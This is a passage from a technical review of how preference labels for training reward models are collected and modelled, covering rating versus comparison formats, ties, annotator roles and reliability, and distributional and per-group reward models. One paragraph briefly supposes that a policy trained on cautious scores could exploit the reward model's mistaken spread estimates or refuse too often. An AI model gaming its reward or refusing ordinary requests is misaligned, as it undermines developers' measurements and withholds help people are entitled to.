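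To test the effect on training, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, supplied the labels because human labels were too expensive at that scale. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from a small language model, and people compared the selected answers with those of a stronger model. The small model won 34% of the time without selection, 39% with the ratings-trained reward model and 45% with the choice-trained one. When people rated the answers instead, selection by the ratings-trained reward model produced a gain of 5.0 points, and selection by the choice-trained one produced a gain of 4.3.

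The researchers inferred that testing in one format favours models trained on that format. But with 553 test prompts, a win rate can easily shift two points by chance, so gains of 5.0 and 4.3 points are effectively equal. The results are better evidence that side-by-side comparison can reveal a difference that ratings miss.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on both human ratings and comparisons. Annotators rated two answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each have a preferred answer.

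| Labels used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Winner only | 91.5 |
| Winner, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Winner, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then winner with strength as a weight | 93.7 |

Ratings and weighted choices did about equally well. Their scores differed by half a point, which chance alone could produce on a test of this size. But the same people gave both labels, one after the other, and someone who has just rated A above B will probably choose A. The correlation between the two kinds of label was 0.90. The experiment therefore shows that training can use either format well, but not that people would express the same views if they were shown only one format.

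The formats also complemented each other. In 46% of the pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one. Their choices captured differences too small for a five-point scale, which may explain why using both kinds of label worked best.

### Strength of preference and ties

Developers often collect the strength of a preference and then ignore it. Bai and colleagues' annotators, for example, used an eight-point scale, but training kept only the winner. Wang and colleagues tried two ways to use the strength, m, which was 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

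margin loss = −log σ(gap − m)

weighted loss = −m × log σ(gap).

Suppose annotators marked the winner "much better" and the reward model already scores it three points higher. The ordinary loss then has a gradient of 0.047 with respect to the score gap, which widens the gap only slightly. Weighting triples the gradient to 0.14, as if the pair appeared three times in the data. The margin version raises it to 0.50 because it treats a three-point lead as a tie.

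The weighted version produced the better reward model, but preference strength made little difference when the researchers trained policies directly on the comparisons with DPO. On Arena Hard, a test judged by GPT-4-Turbo, DPO scored 52.8 without strength, 52.6 with a margin and 52.9 with a weight. The training method mattered far more, as a policy trained with a reward model and the REINFORCE algorithm scored 85.0. Ali and colleagues' comparison of rating scales also suggested that keeping more detail helps, though they created the coarser scales by merging ratings they had already collected.

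Comparisons also leave out how much one prompt matters relative to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no training method can make up for this using comparisons alone. Suppose one policy gives better advice about a drug dose, another writes a better birthday poem, and they are otherwise identical. One group of users cares more about the dose and another cares more about the poem, but both groups agree on which advice is better and which poem is better. The two groups therefore give identical comparisons, and any method that uses those comparisons to pick a single policy will pick the wrong one for one of the groups. Strength labels such as "much better" could help if annotators used them consistently across prompts.

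Ties raise a similar problem. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), dropping ties wastes labels, and merging "slightly better" with "better" loses information. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each answer, an option that *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) also describes.

The way a developer handles ties can make a large difference to the fitted scores. Suppose 45 of 100 annotators prefer A, 15 prefer B and 40 see no difference. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining comparisons and the fitted gap in scores is 1.10, the same as if 75 annotators had preferred A and 25 had preferred B. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, A wins 65% and the gap is 0.62.

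Wang and colleagues did not let annotators call two answers equally good, because they wanted annotators to look harder for differences. If the 40 undecided people choose at random, the gap is also about 0.62. But they may choose out of habit instead. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the second answer won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Annotators may have favoured the answer they read last, although stronger models may also have written more of the second answers.

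### One standard or many opinions?

Annotators also need to know whose standard to apply. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of instructions. Prescriptive instructions set one standard for everyone to follow, such as a social media company's content policy. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own views, so the labels work like survey responses.

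The researchers randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they personally felt the post was hateful | None | 74% | 0.20 |
| Whether it met the criteria for hate speech | Short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Whether it met the criteria for hate speech | Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

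Agreement rose because of the detailed guidelines, not the more formal question. People who got only a short definition seem to have relied on their own opinions.

High agreement shows that people could apply the guidelines, but the guidelines may still define hate speech badly. A model trained on those labels would learn the view of whoever wrote the guidelines. Outsiders can read written guidelines and object to them, though, which is harder with an unstated standard. The experiment collected labels but didn't train models on them, so it doesn't show how much models trained on each set would differ.

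Röttger and colleagues warn against vague instructions that fall between the two kinds, because the resulting labels neither follow one standard nor clearly show how opinions differ. Coyne finds this problem in InstructGPT's instructions, which told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could judge this by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. He suggests such confusion may partly explain the low agreement in preference data.

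### What role do the annotators have?

Developers can use Coyne's three roles for annotators to avoid this confusion. The table shows what each role implies, with two rows for witnesses because evidence about facts and evidence about a community's views need different people and different checks.

| Role | Whom to recruit | Example of a question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
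| Stand-in for the designers | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels | One verdict is usually enough |
| Witness to a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement between annotators | One verdict is usually enough |
| Witness to a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't require agreement | Keep the share who gave each answer |
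| Holder of authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't require agreement | Choose a fair rule, such as a majority vote |

Authority depends on independence from the developer, so a developer can't sensibly treat the same people as both its stand-ins and authorities. It can more easily treat them as both sources of evidence and authorities. For example, people may accept a jury's verdict both because jurors are likely to get the facts right and because they were chosen by lottery.

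The right role for annotators depends on whether a question has an answer independent of anyone's opinion. The question of what is offensive has no such answer, so Coyne would have annotators report community views. He would generally leave a chatbot's tone to its designers, partly because the chatbot is their product.

Coyne accepts that the question of who won the 2020 US presidential election has a factual answer. He would still give a representative group authority over whether a chatbot should state it, because he thinks refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Someone who thinks a chatbot should always state established facts would reject that classification, so the scheme clarifies the dispute without settling it. Developers would also have to decide how much weight to give each group's judgements in the final reward, which Coyne says is also a question for one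 of the three roles.

Telling people how a developer will use their answers may also change those answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people who believed they were shaping a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it better norms. A developer may want this from people with authority, but it makes their labels a less reliable record of their ordinary preferences.

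### Training annotators to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to choose in ways that fit the statistical model, whereas researchers usually try to adjust the model to fit people's choices. They worked with simple games, where a model has to rely on an assumption about what people compare when they watch two clips.

The usual assumption is that people compare the points earned within each clip. An alternative is that they compare regret, which is how many points the player's decisions cost relative to the best possible play:

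regret = the sum, over all moves, of [best total still possible before the move − best total possible after choosing it].

In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle loses one point per move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose two three-move clips both start six moves from the destination. In clip A, the vehicle drives away from the destination and collects two coins, scoring −1. In clip B, it drives straight towards the destination, scoring −3.

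A has earned two more points than B, so the usual model predicts that 88% of people will choose A. But the vehicle in A is now nine moves away and can finish with at most 40 points, compared with 44 in B. B's regret is therefore four points lower, and the same model applied to regret predicts that 98% will choose B. If people judge by regret but the reward model is trained as if they were counting points, it may wrongly learn that coins are bad.

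The researchers taught all the participants how their game's scoring worked, then tried to move their choices towards one rule or the other.

| Method | People per group | Moved towards points earned? | Moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the points or regret for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to work it out | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game, then testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
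| Changing only the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant effect |

In the last experiment, the neutral question was which path people preferred. The two alternatives were which path had "better immediate outcomes" and which reflected "better decision-making". The rewards learned from answers to either alternative were better than those learned from answers to the neutral question, even though the shift towards regret was not statistically significant. With nine people per group, another sample could easily give a different result.

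Labels that fit the model better did not always produce a better reward. After people learned to count points, their choices were more predictable, but training on those choices led to near-perfect play less often than training on ordinary ones. The paper concludes that every training method improved the learned reward, but its results contradict this.

The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering a reward from judgements about points. For example, if each move costs one point, adding two points to every move changes no comparison between clips of equal length. But each move then earns a point, so an agent would do best to drive around forever.

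In these games, training people to follow a rule could improve measurement because the researchers knew the true goal and could check the labels against it. Outside a game, the same training could distort what people want. For example, annotators who learn to count only what happens within a clip may ignore a car that is about to crash when the clip ends.

Training people was also less necessary than changing the preference model. In the second game, untrained people fit the regret model better than trained people fit the points model. The choice between these models matters less for most chatbot training, where annotators judge a single reply, than for agents that act over many steps.

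### Asking for reasons

Annotators' reasons can help prevent causal confusion, in which a reward model learns an accidental cue, as in the CoinRun example. If an annotator always chooses a large red box over a small blue one, the explanation "because it is larger" shows that size matters and colour doesn't. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that uses such explanations.

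ReCouPLe represents a clip as a list of numbers, φ. A language model turns the reason into another list, ψ, of the same length. The method then splits φ into two parts:

part related to the reason = [(φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)] × ψ

remaining part = φ − part related to the reason.

Suppose φ has two numbers, the first for size and the second for colour. If φ is (3, 4) and the reason "larger" is (1, 0), the related part is (3, 0) and the remaining part is (0, 4). Both parts contribute to the clip's reward, but training makes the related part explain the annotator's choice. The strict version of ReCouPLe pushes the reward from the remaining part to be equal for both clips. The looser version allows that reward to differ between the clips, but favours a larger difference in the reward from the related part.

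The researchers trained reward models on three robot tasks and tested them on an unfamiliar one, which involved picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Without reasons, the reward model identified the better clip 54.7% of the time, barely above chance. With reasons, accuracy was 66.3% for the strict version and 62.7% for the looser one. Another method that received the same reasons but did not split the clips scored only 55.3%. The gain therefore depended on how training used the reasons. On one familiar task, adding reasons lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 84.3% and 82.3%.

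In another test, size and colour always went together within each training task, and the researchers then swapped the colours. After training on two tasks, average accuracy was 71% without reasons and 88% with the strict version. After four tasks, it was 86% and 88%, so more varied tasks provided most of the benefit that reasons did. But when the model had to work from camera images, reasons still raised accuracy after four tasks from about 71% to 98%.

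Annotators may not need to explain every choice. Accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task was 60% when none of the comparisons had a reason, 78% when a quarter did, and 82% when all did.

A program generated all these preferences and reasons from the true reward, so the reasons were never mistaken or invented after the fact. People who form a view on the spot may also make up a reason for it. Wang and colleagues collected written justifications from real annotators and trained a model to write a justification before naming the better answer. The model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a similar model that named only the winner. Collecting explanations therefore doesn't automatically make a reward model more accurate. The two studies used reasons very differently, though, so this result doesn't show that ReCouPLe would fail with people.

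### More people per item or more items?

A developer who can afford 1,000 labels could collect one on each of 1,000 pairs or 20 on each of 50. The better choice depends on what it wants to learn. Suppose it wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. With n pairs and k people per pair,

variance of the overall estimate = b/n + w/(nk)

variance of the estimate for one pair = w/k.

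Here b measures how much the true share varies between pairs, and w measures how much people differ when judging the same pair. If the average share is 50% and it typically varies by 20 points between pairs, b is 0.04 and w is 0.21. These values give the following typical errors.

| Pairs | People per pair | Error in the overall share | Error for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points | 46 points |
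| 200 | 5 | 2.0 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 20 | 3.2 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.5 points | 5 points |

To learn a pattern that holds across many pairs, a developer does better to label more pairs once each. Finding out how opinion divides on a particular pair requires many people to judge it. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. They cite a study that had 641 annotators but covered only 15 posts.

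The calculation assumes that every label comes from a different person. If people's preference for long answers varies by ten points and only ten people supply the 1,000 labels, the error in the overall share rises from 1.6 to about 3.5 points. With 100 people, it is about 1.8. Having the same ten people label more pairs would barely help, because most of the error comes from which people were chosen.

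Collecting several labels and keeping only the majority vote also wastes information. When two answers are almost equally popular, a single label picks the more popular one slightly more than half the time. With a majority vote of three people, the margin over one half is about 1.5 times as large. The number of labels needed to identify the more popular answer falls with the square of this margin, so a majority vote is as informative as about 2.25 single labels but takes three to produce.

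Wang and colleagues paid for three to five labels per pair and kept the three most similar. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three still varied widely, and another 22% on which the average showed no clear preference. These steps raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.88. But keeping the most similar labels would raise agreement even if everyone had answered at random, so the increase doesn't prove that the remaining labels are more accurate. The filtering also means the reward model isn't trained on the pairs that divided people most.

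### Choosing which questions to ask

Developers can also save money by asking for feedback only when the model is uncertain, which is called active query selection. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with four simulated trainers who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The agents received the ordinary reward for their task, and the trainers also marked some of the agents' actions as right or wrong.

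The method estimates each trainer's reliability as answers come in. If a trainer's answers are correct with probability C, each mark of "right" multiplies the odds in favour of an action by C/(1 − C). That factor is 4 for a trainer who is correct 80% of the time and 0.43 for one who is correct 30% of the time, so the second trainer's approval counts against the action.

After each run, the method requests feedback on the actions with the highest uncertainty. If an action has probability p of being the best of N possible actions, the calculation is

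p′ = p / [p + (1 − p)/(N − 1)]

uncertainty = −p′ log₂ p′ − (1 − p′) log₂(1 − p′).

With four possible actions, uncertainty reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 25%, the value p would have if nothing distinguished the actions. When p is 50%, uncertainty falls to 0.81.

The most realistic test involved giving insulin to virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The table shows how much of the time their blood glucose stayed in the healthy range during training.

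| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all, and choosing the queries added another five to eight points. The experiment used only three virtual patients, with five training runs each, and a trained program took the place of human experts.

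Query selection made almost no difference in Taxi, a game with many good routes. Total reward over training was 209.8 with selection and 209.2 with random queries. Selection raised total reward from 19.1 to 26.4 in the most restricted version of another game, Frozen Lake, where the agent had to pass through narrow gates. Erskine and colleagues suggest that when several actions are equally good, the estimate of which is best is uncertain even though the choice hardly matters, so the method uses queries on decisions that feedback can't improve.

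Disagreement between people can cause the same waste. If ten annotators split five to five over a pair of answers, the true share of people who prefer the first answer could easily be 35% or 65%, so more labels would help. If 1,000 annotators split 500 to 500, the developer already knows that opinion is evenly divided. A reward model predicts a 50% chance in both cases, so a method that selects pairs with predictions near 50% would keep collecting labels for the second pair, even though they would add little information.

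One alternative is to ask about pairs on which several reward models disagree. Christiano and colleagues tried this, as did Páez Franco. After 1,000 evenly split labels, the models should all predict about 50%, so they would no longer disagree and the method would select other pairs. But in both studies, it sometimes did worse than selecting pairs at random.

Choosing queries this way also changes which comparisons enter the data, and therefore changes the Borda counts. A developer may still want more answers on a pair that divides people evenly, to learn who is on each side, but this works only if the developer records who gave each answer.

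## Can training use disagreement instead of averaging it away?

Developers can model disagreement instead of fitting one score to everyone's comparisons. They can estimate how reliable each annotator is, predict a range of scores for each output, or train several reward models for people with different preferences. Each approach assumes something about why people disagree, and if that assumption is wrong, developers can discard a minority's considered view as a mistake or keep real mistakes as if they were preferences.

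### Estimating whom to trust

Labels from more careful annotators should arguably count for more. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimate which annotators are more careful without using a set of correct answers. They assume that every comparison has one noise-free answer and that each annotator has a fixed probability η of reporting it, which they treat as the annotator's reliability.

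Training then alternates between two steps, a statistical technique called expectation-maximisation. One step estimates the probability w that a recorded label is correct. If p is the probability that the current policy gives to the annotator's choice under the Bradley–Terry formula, then

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

The other step trains the policy on

loss = −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

and moves each annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels.

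Suppose an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 makes a choice that the policy gives a 20% chance. Then w is 0.69, and the label pushes the policy towards that choice with a strength of 0.49 (the gradient with respect to the score gap), compared with 0.80 under ordinary DPO. If the policy gives the choice only a 1% chance, the push is 0.07 instead of 0.99, so a label that strongly conflicts with what the policy has learned from the rest of the data loses most of its influence. If an annotator's reliability is below one half, their labels push the policy away from their choices.

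The method can catch obvious labeling mistakes. One prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 to classify a text about a film. The answer marked as preferred gave the right number, then invented and solved several unrelated problems. The method estimated a probability of about 4% that this preference label was correct.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses datasets in which several people judged each pair. Its method, RGPO, estimates how often each annotator says "A", "tie" or "B" when the underlying answer is A, a tie or B. This can reveal habits, such as overusing ties, that a single reliability number would not show. RGPO then infers the most probable answer for each pair, drops the pairs it infers to be ties, and gives more weight to the remaining pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

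Both teams trained Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, whose 227 annotators have ID numbers, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. In this test, a language model compares the trained model's answers with a reference model's. The table shows win rates corrected for answer length.

| Method | Ordinary DPO | With reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| RGPO | 35.6% | 38.3% |

Without any preference training, the model scored about 30% in both studies.

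Most of RGPO's gain came from choosing better labels. When Huang and colleagues removed the agreement weights, the win rate fell only to 37.5%. When they removed the reliability estimates, it fell to 35.8%, about the same as ordinary DPO. The weights could have had only a small effect, because the published formula keeps them between 0.50 for an even split and 0.88 for a unanimous pair. The reliability estimates changed the data more, raising the share of MultiPref pairs treated as ties from 12% to 29%, so the policy learned from fewer disputed pairs.

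Both methods can improve results without annotator identities. When Cao and colleagues treated all the labels in a dataset without identities as one person's, a Mistral model's win rate rose by 7.0 points, compared with 3.0 on MultiPref. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify annotators either, so Huang and colleagues used each score's position in the list in place of an identity, and the win rate still rose by three points. Part of the benefit therefore probably comes from softening or dropping doubtful labels, whoever gave them.

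The 7.0-point gain also depended on starting reliability at 0.9. Starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave gains of only 2.4 to 2.9 points.

### Reversing an annotator's labels

An annotator who is always wrong is more useful than one who guesses, because a developer can reverse their answers. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, built a method for simulated control tasks around this idea. It gives annotator k a trust value α, which can be negative:

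P(annotator k prefers A to B) = σ(α × [R(A) − R(B)]).

Here R is a reward model that all the annotators share. An annotator's choices raise the scores of the clips they prefer when their trust value is near 1, have little effect when it is near 0, and lower those scores when it is negative. Training fits the trust values and the reward model together, and no two annotators need to judge the same pair.

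Reversing the sign of every trust value and every reward leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, but a robot trained on the reversed rewards would learn the opposite behaviour. To choose between these two solutions, Hosseini and colleagues start with all rewards at zero and all trust values equal. The first updates then follow the majority, and the trust values start to differ afterwards.

In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who preferred the opposite, this procedure found the right direction in all 200 runs. When the starting rewards were large and random, it did so in only 36% of runs. With one reliable annotator and three opposed ones, it got the direction wrong every time.

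The method worked well when the majority was right. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, standard training had a success rate near zero when one in four annotators was opposed, while the new method reached about 85%. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, replacing one of three random annotators with an opposed one raised the agent's reward from 263 to 533, because the opposed annotator's answers carried information that the random annotator's did not.

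The method mostly ignored simulated annotators who gave reversed answers only a quarter or half of the time, because their trust values ended up near zero or slightly positive.

### How a consistent minority becomes an error

These methods judge annotators by how well they fit a shared answer, which the majority largely determines. Suppose 80 annotators always prefer a short answer, 20 always prefer a thorough one, and nobody makes mistakes. Reliability starts at 0.9 for everyone, and the policy starts with no preference and fits the weighted labels exactly in each round. RE-PO's two steps then give these results.

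| Round | Predicted chance of preferring the short answer | Majority's reliability | Minority's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 74% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 99.98% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Ordinary training would have stopped at 80%, the true share. Here, the minority's reliability drops below one half in the third round, and from then on each of their votes for the thorough answer counts in favour of the short one. Hosseini and colleagues' method would have the same effect, because it would give these 20 people negative trust values.

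Real groups agree on many things, which makes the problem less extreme but harder to notice. If the minority shares the majority's view on 70% of pairs, its estimated reliability settles at about 0.7, the same score a careless annotator would receive for getting 30% of pairs wrong. The method then treats the minority's choices on the disputed pairs as errors.

RGPO gives disputed pairs less weight, but it can lose this safeguard if it discounts annotators who often dissent. When five equally reliable annotators split four to one on a pair, the pair gets a weight of 0.64. If the dissenter's estimated reliability falls to zero because they usually disagree with the others, the remaining four votes count as unanimous and the weight rises to 0.88.

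RGPO gives annotators lower reliability scores when their labels differ from the underlying answer, even though Huang and colleagues describe that answer as only a statistical summary of conflicting labels, "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer." They also found that the lowest scores on MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs. Those scores are therefore less likely to reflect minority values, but the method may be rating people as unreliable because it has little data on them.

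Hosseini and colleagues accept the objection, saying that negative trust is appropriate only when annotators share an underlying goal. Without one, they say, reversing a dissenter's labels could "override valid preferences". Cao and colleagues acknowledge a different failure, in which a badly misaligned starting model assigns high confidence to incorrect labels.

Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreement in MultiPref to individual taste, which makes the dataset a difficult case for the assumption that there is one correct answer. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference pairs in modern datasets are corrupted or inconsistent.

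The higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2 don't show which view is right. A language model judges all the answers, and if its preferences match the majority's, overriding a real minority could raise the score. A more direct test would be to train a separate reward model on some of the choices made by annotators with low reliability and see whether it predicts their other choices. If it did, that would mean they were applying a standard of their own.

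### Predicting a range of scores

A reward model can also represent disagreement without resolving it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell train a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each output. The distribution is narrow for a reply that everyone finds acceptable and wide for one that draws both favourable and strongly unfavourable judgements.

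The simpler version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each output and assumes that scores follow a bell curve. If annotators preferred A to B, the loss is

loss = −log Φ([μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[s(A)² + s(B)²]),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A wide spread for either output pulls the predicted choice towards 50%, even if the means are far apart.

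The categorical version gives each output a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores instead of assuming a bell curve, so it can represent an output for which half the judgements are very high and half very low. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B, with a tie counting as half.

To be cautious, the developer can rank each output by a score near the bottom of its range. The researchers used the 1% quantile, the score that an output would exceed 99% of the time. For a bell curve, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. If a harmful reply has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, its cautious score is −3.66. A refusal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.67, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

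The researchers tested this on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels described earlier. The table shows how the models scored the same 187 pairs of safe and harmful replies.

| Reward model | How it ranked replies | Scored the harmful reply higher | Matched human choices about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
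| Mean and spread | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With cautious ranking, the categorical model placed the harmful reply first in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. The improvement came entirely from the cautious ranking, because when the researchers used mean scores instead, both distributional models placed the harmful reply first more often than the standard model did.

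These tests cover only reward models, which the researchers didn't use to train a chatbot. A policy trained to earn high cautious scores might learn to produce outputs for which the reward model wrongly predicts a narrow spread. It might also refuse too often, which the helpfulness figures would not show because they measure choices between existing replies to harmless prompts.

Developers can also use the spread to detect that something is missing from the data. The researchers calculated what share of the variation in scores came from differences between outputs rather than disagreement about the same output. For the model that predicts a mean and a spread, the share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 with harmlessness labels alone, but only 0.53 with the mixture. For the categorical model, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. The fall with mixed labels is informative,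 but no particular value indicates a problem, because the two models gave different values on the same data.

Giving extra weight to bad reactions makes more sense for safety than for taste. If a reply is unacceptable under one of two reasonable standards, avoiding it may be wise. But the same caution would rank a joke that most people love and a few dislike below one that nobody minds. The choice of quantile determines how much a few bad reactions count, and developers can't derive it from the data.

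### Why comparisons don't reveal the spread

A comparison shows only which output won, so many combinations of means and spreads can produce the same result. For example, each of the three rows below predicts that A beats B 60% of the time.

| Mean and spread of A | Mean and spread of B | Winner under the 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 and 1 | 0 and 1 | A |
| 1 and 3.9 | 0 and 0.6 | B |
| 1 and 0.6 | 0 and 3.9 | A |

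A is the divisive output in the second row, and B is in the third. A developer who has only this pair can't tell these cases apart, however many people judge it. Comparisons with other outputs narrow the possibilities, but most preference datasets contain only a few outputs per prompt, so the network has to estimate from similar cases.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that some ambiguity remains even if people compare every possible pair. Predictions stay the same if you add a constant to all the means, or multiply all the means and spreads by the same positive number. This ambiguity by itself doesn't affect a cautious ranking, because it shifts or stretches every output's cautious score in the same way. But it means nobody can tell whether a spread of 2 is large, or compare spreads between two separately trained models.

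Their solution is to collect two extra labels for each response. One records whether the response clears a low bar and the other whether it clears a high bar, which amounts to sorting responses into bad, normal and good. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that match the shares clearing the low bar τ₁ and the high bar τ₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements put a response above the low bar and 16% put it above the high bar, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean is 0 and the spread is 1. If the shares for another response are 60% and 40%, its mean is also 0, but its spread is 3.9. Annotators comparing the two responses directly would split evenly, and that result would not show that the spreads differ.

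Fang and colleagues trained the reward model on comparisons and bar labels together. For the comparisons, they used the share of annotators who preferred each answer. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on MultiPref.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P, a second test |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, trained on shares | 71.7% | 59.3% |
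| Single score, trained on majority votes | 75.9% | 57.1% |
| Mean and spread, comparisons only | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| Mean and spread, with bar labels | 80.4% | 58.2% |

The bar labels raised accuracy by about seven points on the first test and half a point on the second, where the simplest model did best. In this version, the labels came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a strong language model, so some of the gain may come from copying that model's judgments of quality. Researchers could check this by giving the same labels to a model that predicts a single score.

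The source of the labels matters even more for interpreting the spread. In theory, the bar labels measure how much people disagree because the same people supply both the comparisons and the bar labels. If a language model judges each response instead, the labels reflect where that model would place it, not how many people would call it bad. The method solves the problem mathematically, but the experiments don't show that it recovers the spread of human opinion.

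Fang and colleagues went further than the earlier work by training policies. When they trained a small Llama policy with PPO, its quality kept improving under the reward models with bar labels but soon fell under the model trained on majority votes and the one that learned spreads from comparisons alone. Cautious scores also led to better picks when the researchers used the reward models to choose the best of several answers. They measured quality in both tests with another reward model, so it is still unknown whether people would prefer the results.

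### Training a reward model for each group

If annotators belong to groups with different but stable preferences, a developer can give each group its own reward model. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried an algorithm that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024. The algorithm looks for reward models and group memberships that together make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each annotator joins the group whose reward model best explains their choices:

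group of annotator i = the k that maximises the sum of log P_k(each choice i made).

The final step trains a separate policy for each group. *PrefMoE*'s mixture, by contrast, can't give two people different scores for the same clip.

Shashidhar and colleagues used the comparisons of Reddit summaries from OpenAI's summarisation project. They trained a model to describe each of 21 workers by a short list of numbers, then put workers with similar lists together to form two groups. A single reward model for all the workers picked the preferred summary in 52.1% of unseen pairs, while separate models for the two groups did so in 53.2% and 52.7%.

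The researchers call the work preliminary, and it offers little support for clustering. All three models barely beat guessing, although the project's labellers agreed 72% of the time. The researchers report the single model's accuracy only for all workers combined, so the groups' own pairs may have been easier to predict. A split into random groups would be a useful comparison.

The groups may also be due to chance. When the researchers represented each worker with a list of eight numbers, they highlighted one pair of workers with a similarity of 0.80 and another with −0.88, on a scale from −1 to 1. But 21 lists of eight random numbers would contain about two pairs that extreme. When the researchers used lists of 16 numbers, different workers were the most alike.

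### How much data do groups need?

A developer could group people by nationality, gender or politics instead of clustering them by their choices, but Ali and colleagues found a great deal of disagreement within such groups. Clustering can find groups that cut across demographics, but it needs many comparisons from each person.

Suppose one group picks the longer answer 70% of the time and another picks it 30% of the time. Assigning a person to the more likely group would be wrong 30% of the time after one comparison, 16% after five and 5% after 15. If the groups differ on only a quarter of the pairs, a person has to judge about 60 pairs to cover 15 on which the groups differ. MultiPref's annotators gave an average of 184 labels each, which might be enough, but the typical PRISM participant completed only six conversations.

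Splitting the data also makes each reward model less precise. With four equal groups, each model has a quarter of the comparisons, so the typical random error in an estimated win rate doubles. For a group that makes up 5% of the pool, the error would be about 4.5 times as large as with the full data. Groups can share most of a network and have separate final layers, which reduces the loss of precision, but the model still needs examples of a small group's unusual preferences in that group's own data.

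Developers also have to choose how many groups to use. Having too few makes the algorithm average away differences within each group, while having too many may lead it to put the careless annotators in a group of their own and learn a reward model from their mistakes.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Separate reward models show what each group wants, but a developer who releases one model for everyone still has to combine them. Averaging the groups' scores lets large groups or strong preferences dominate. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, instead protects the group that would be worst off. Fang and colleagues class it with methods that use information about annotators to learn rewards for groups or individuals. Leaving out the drift penalty, its aim is to

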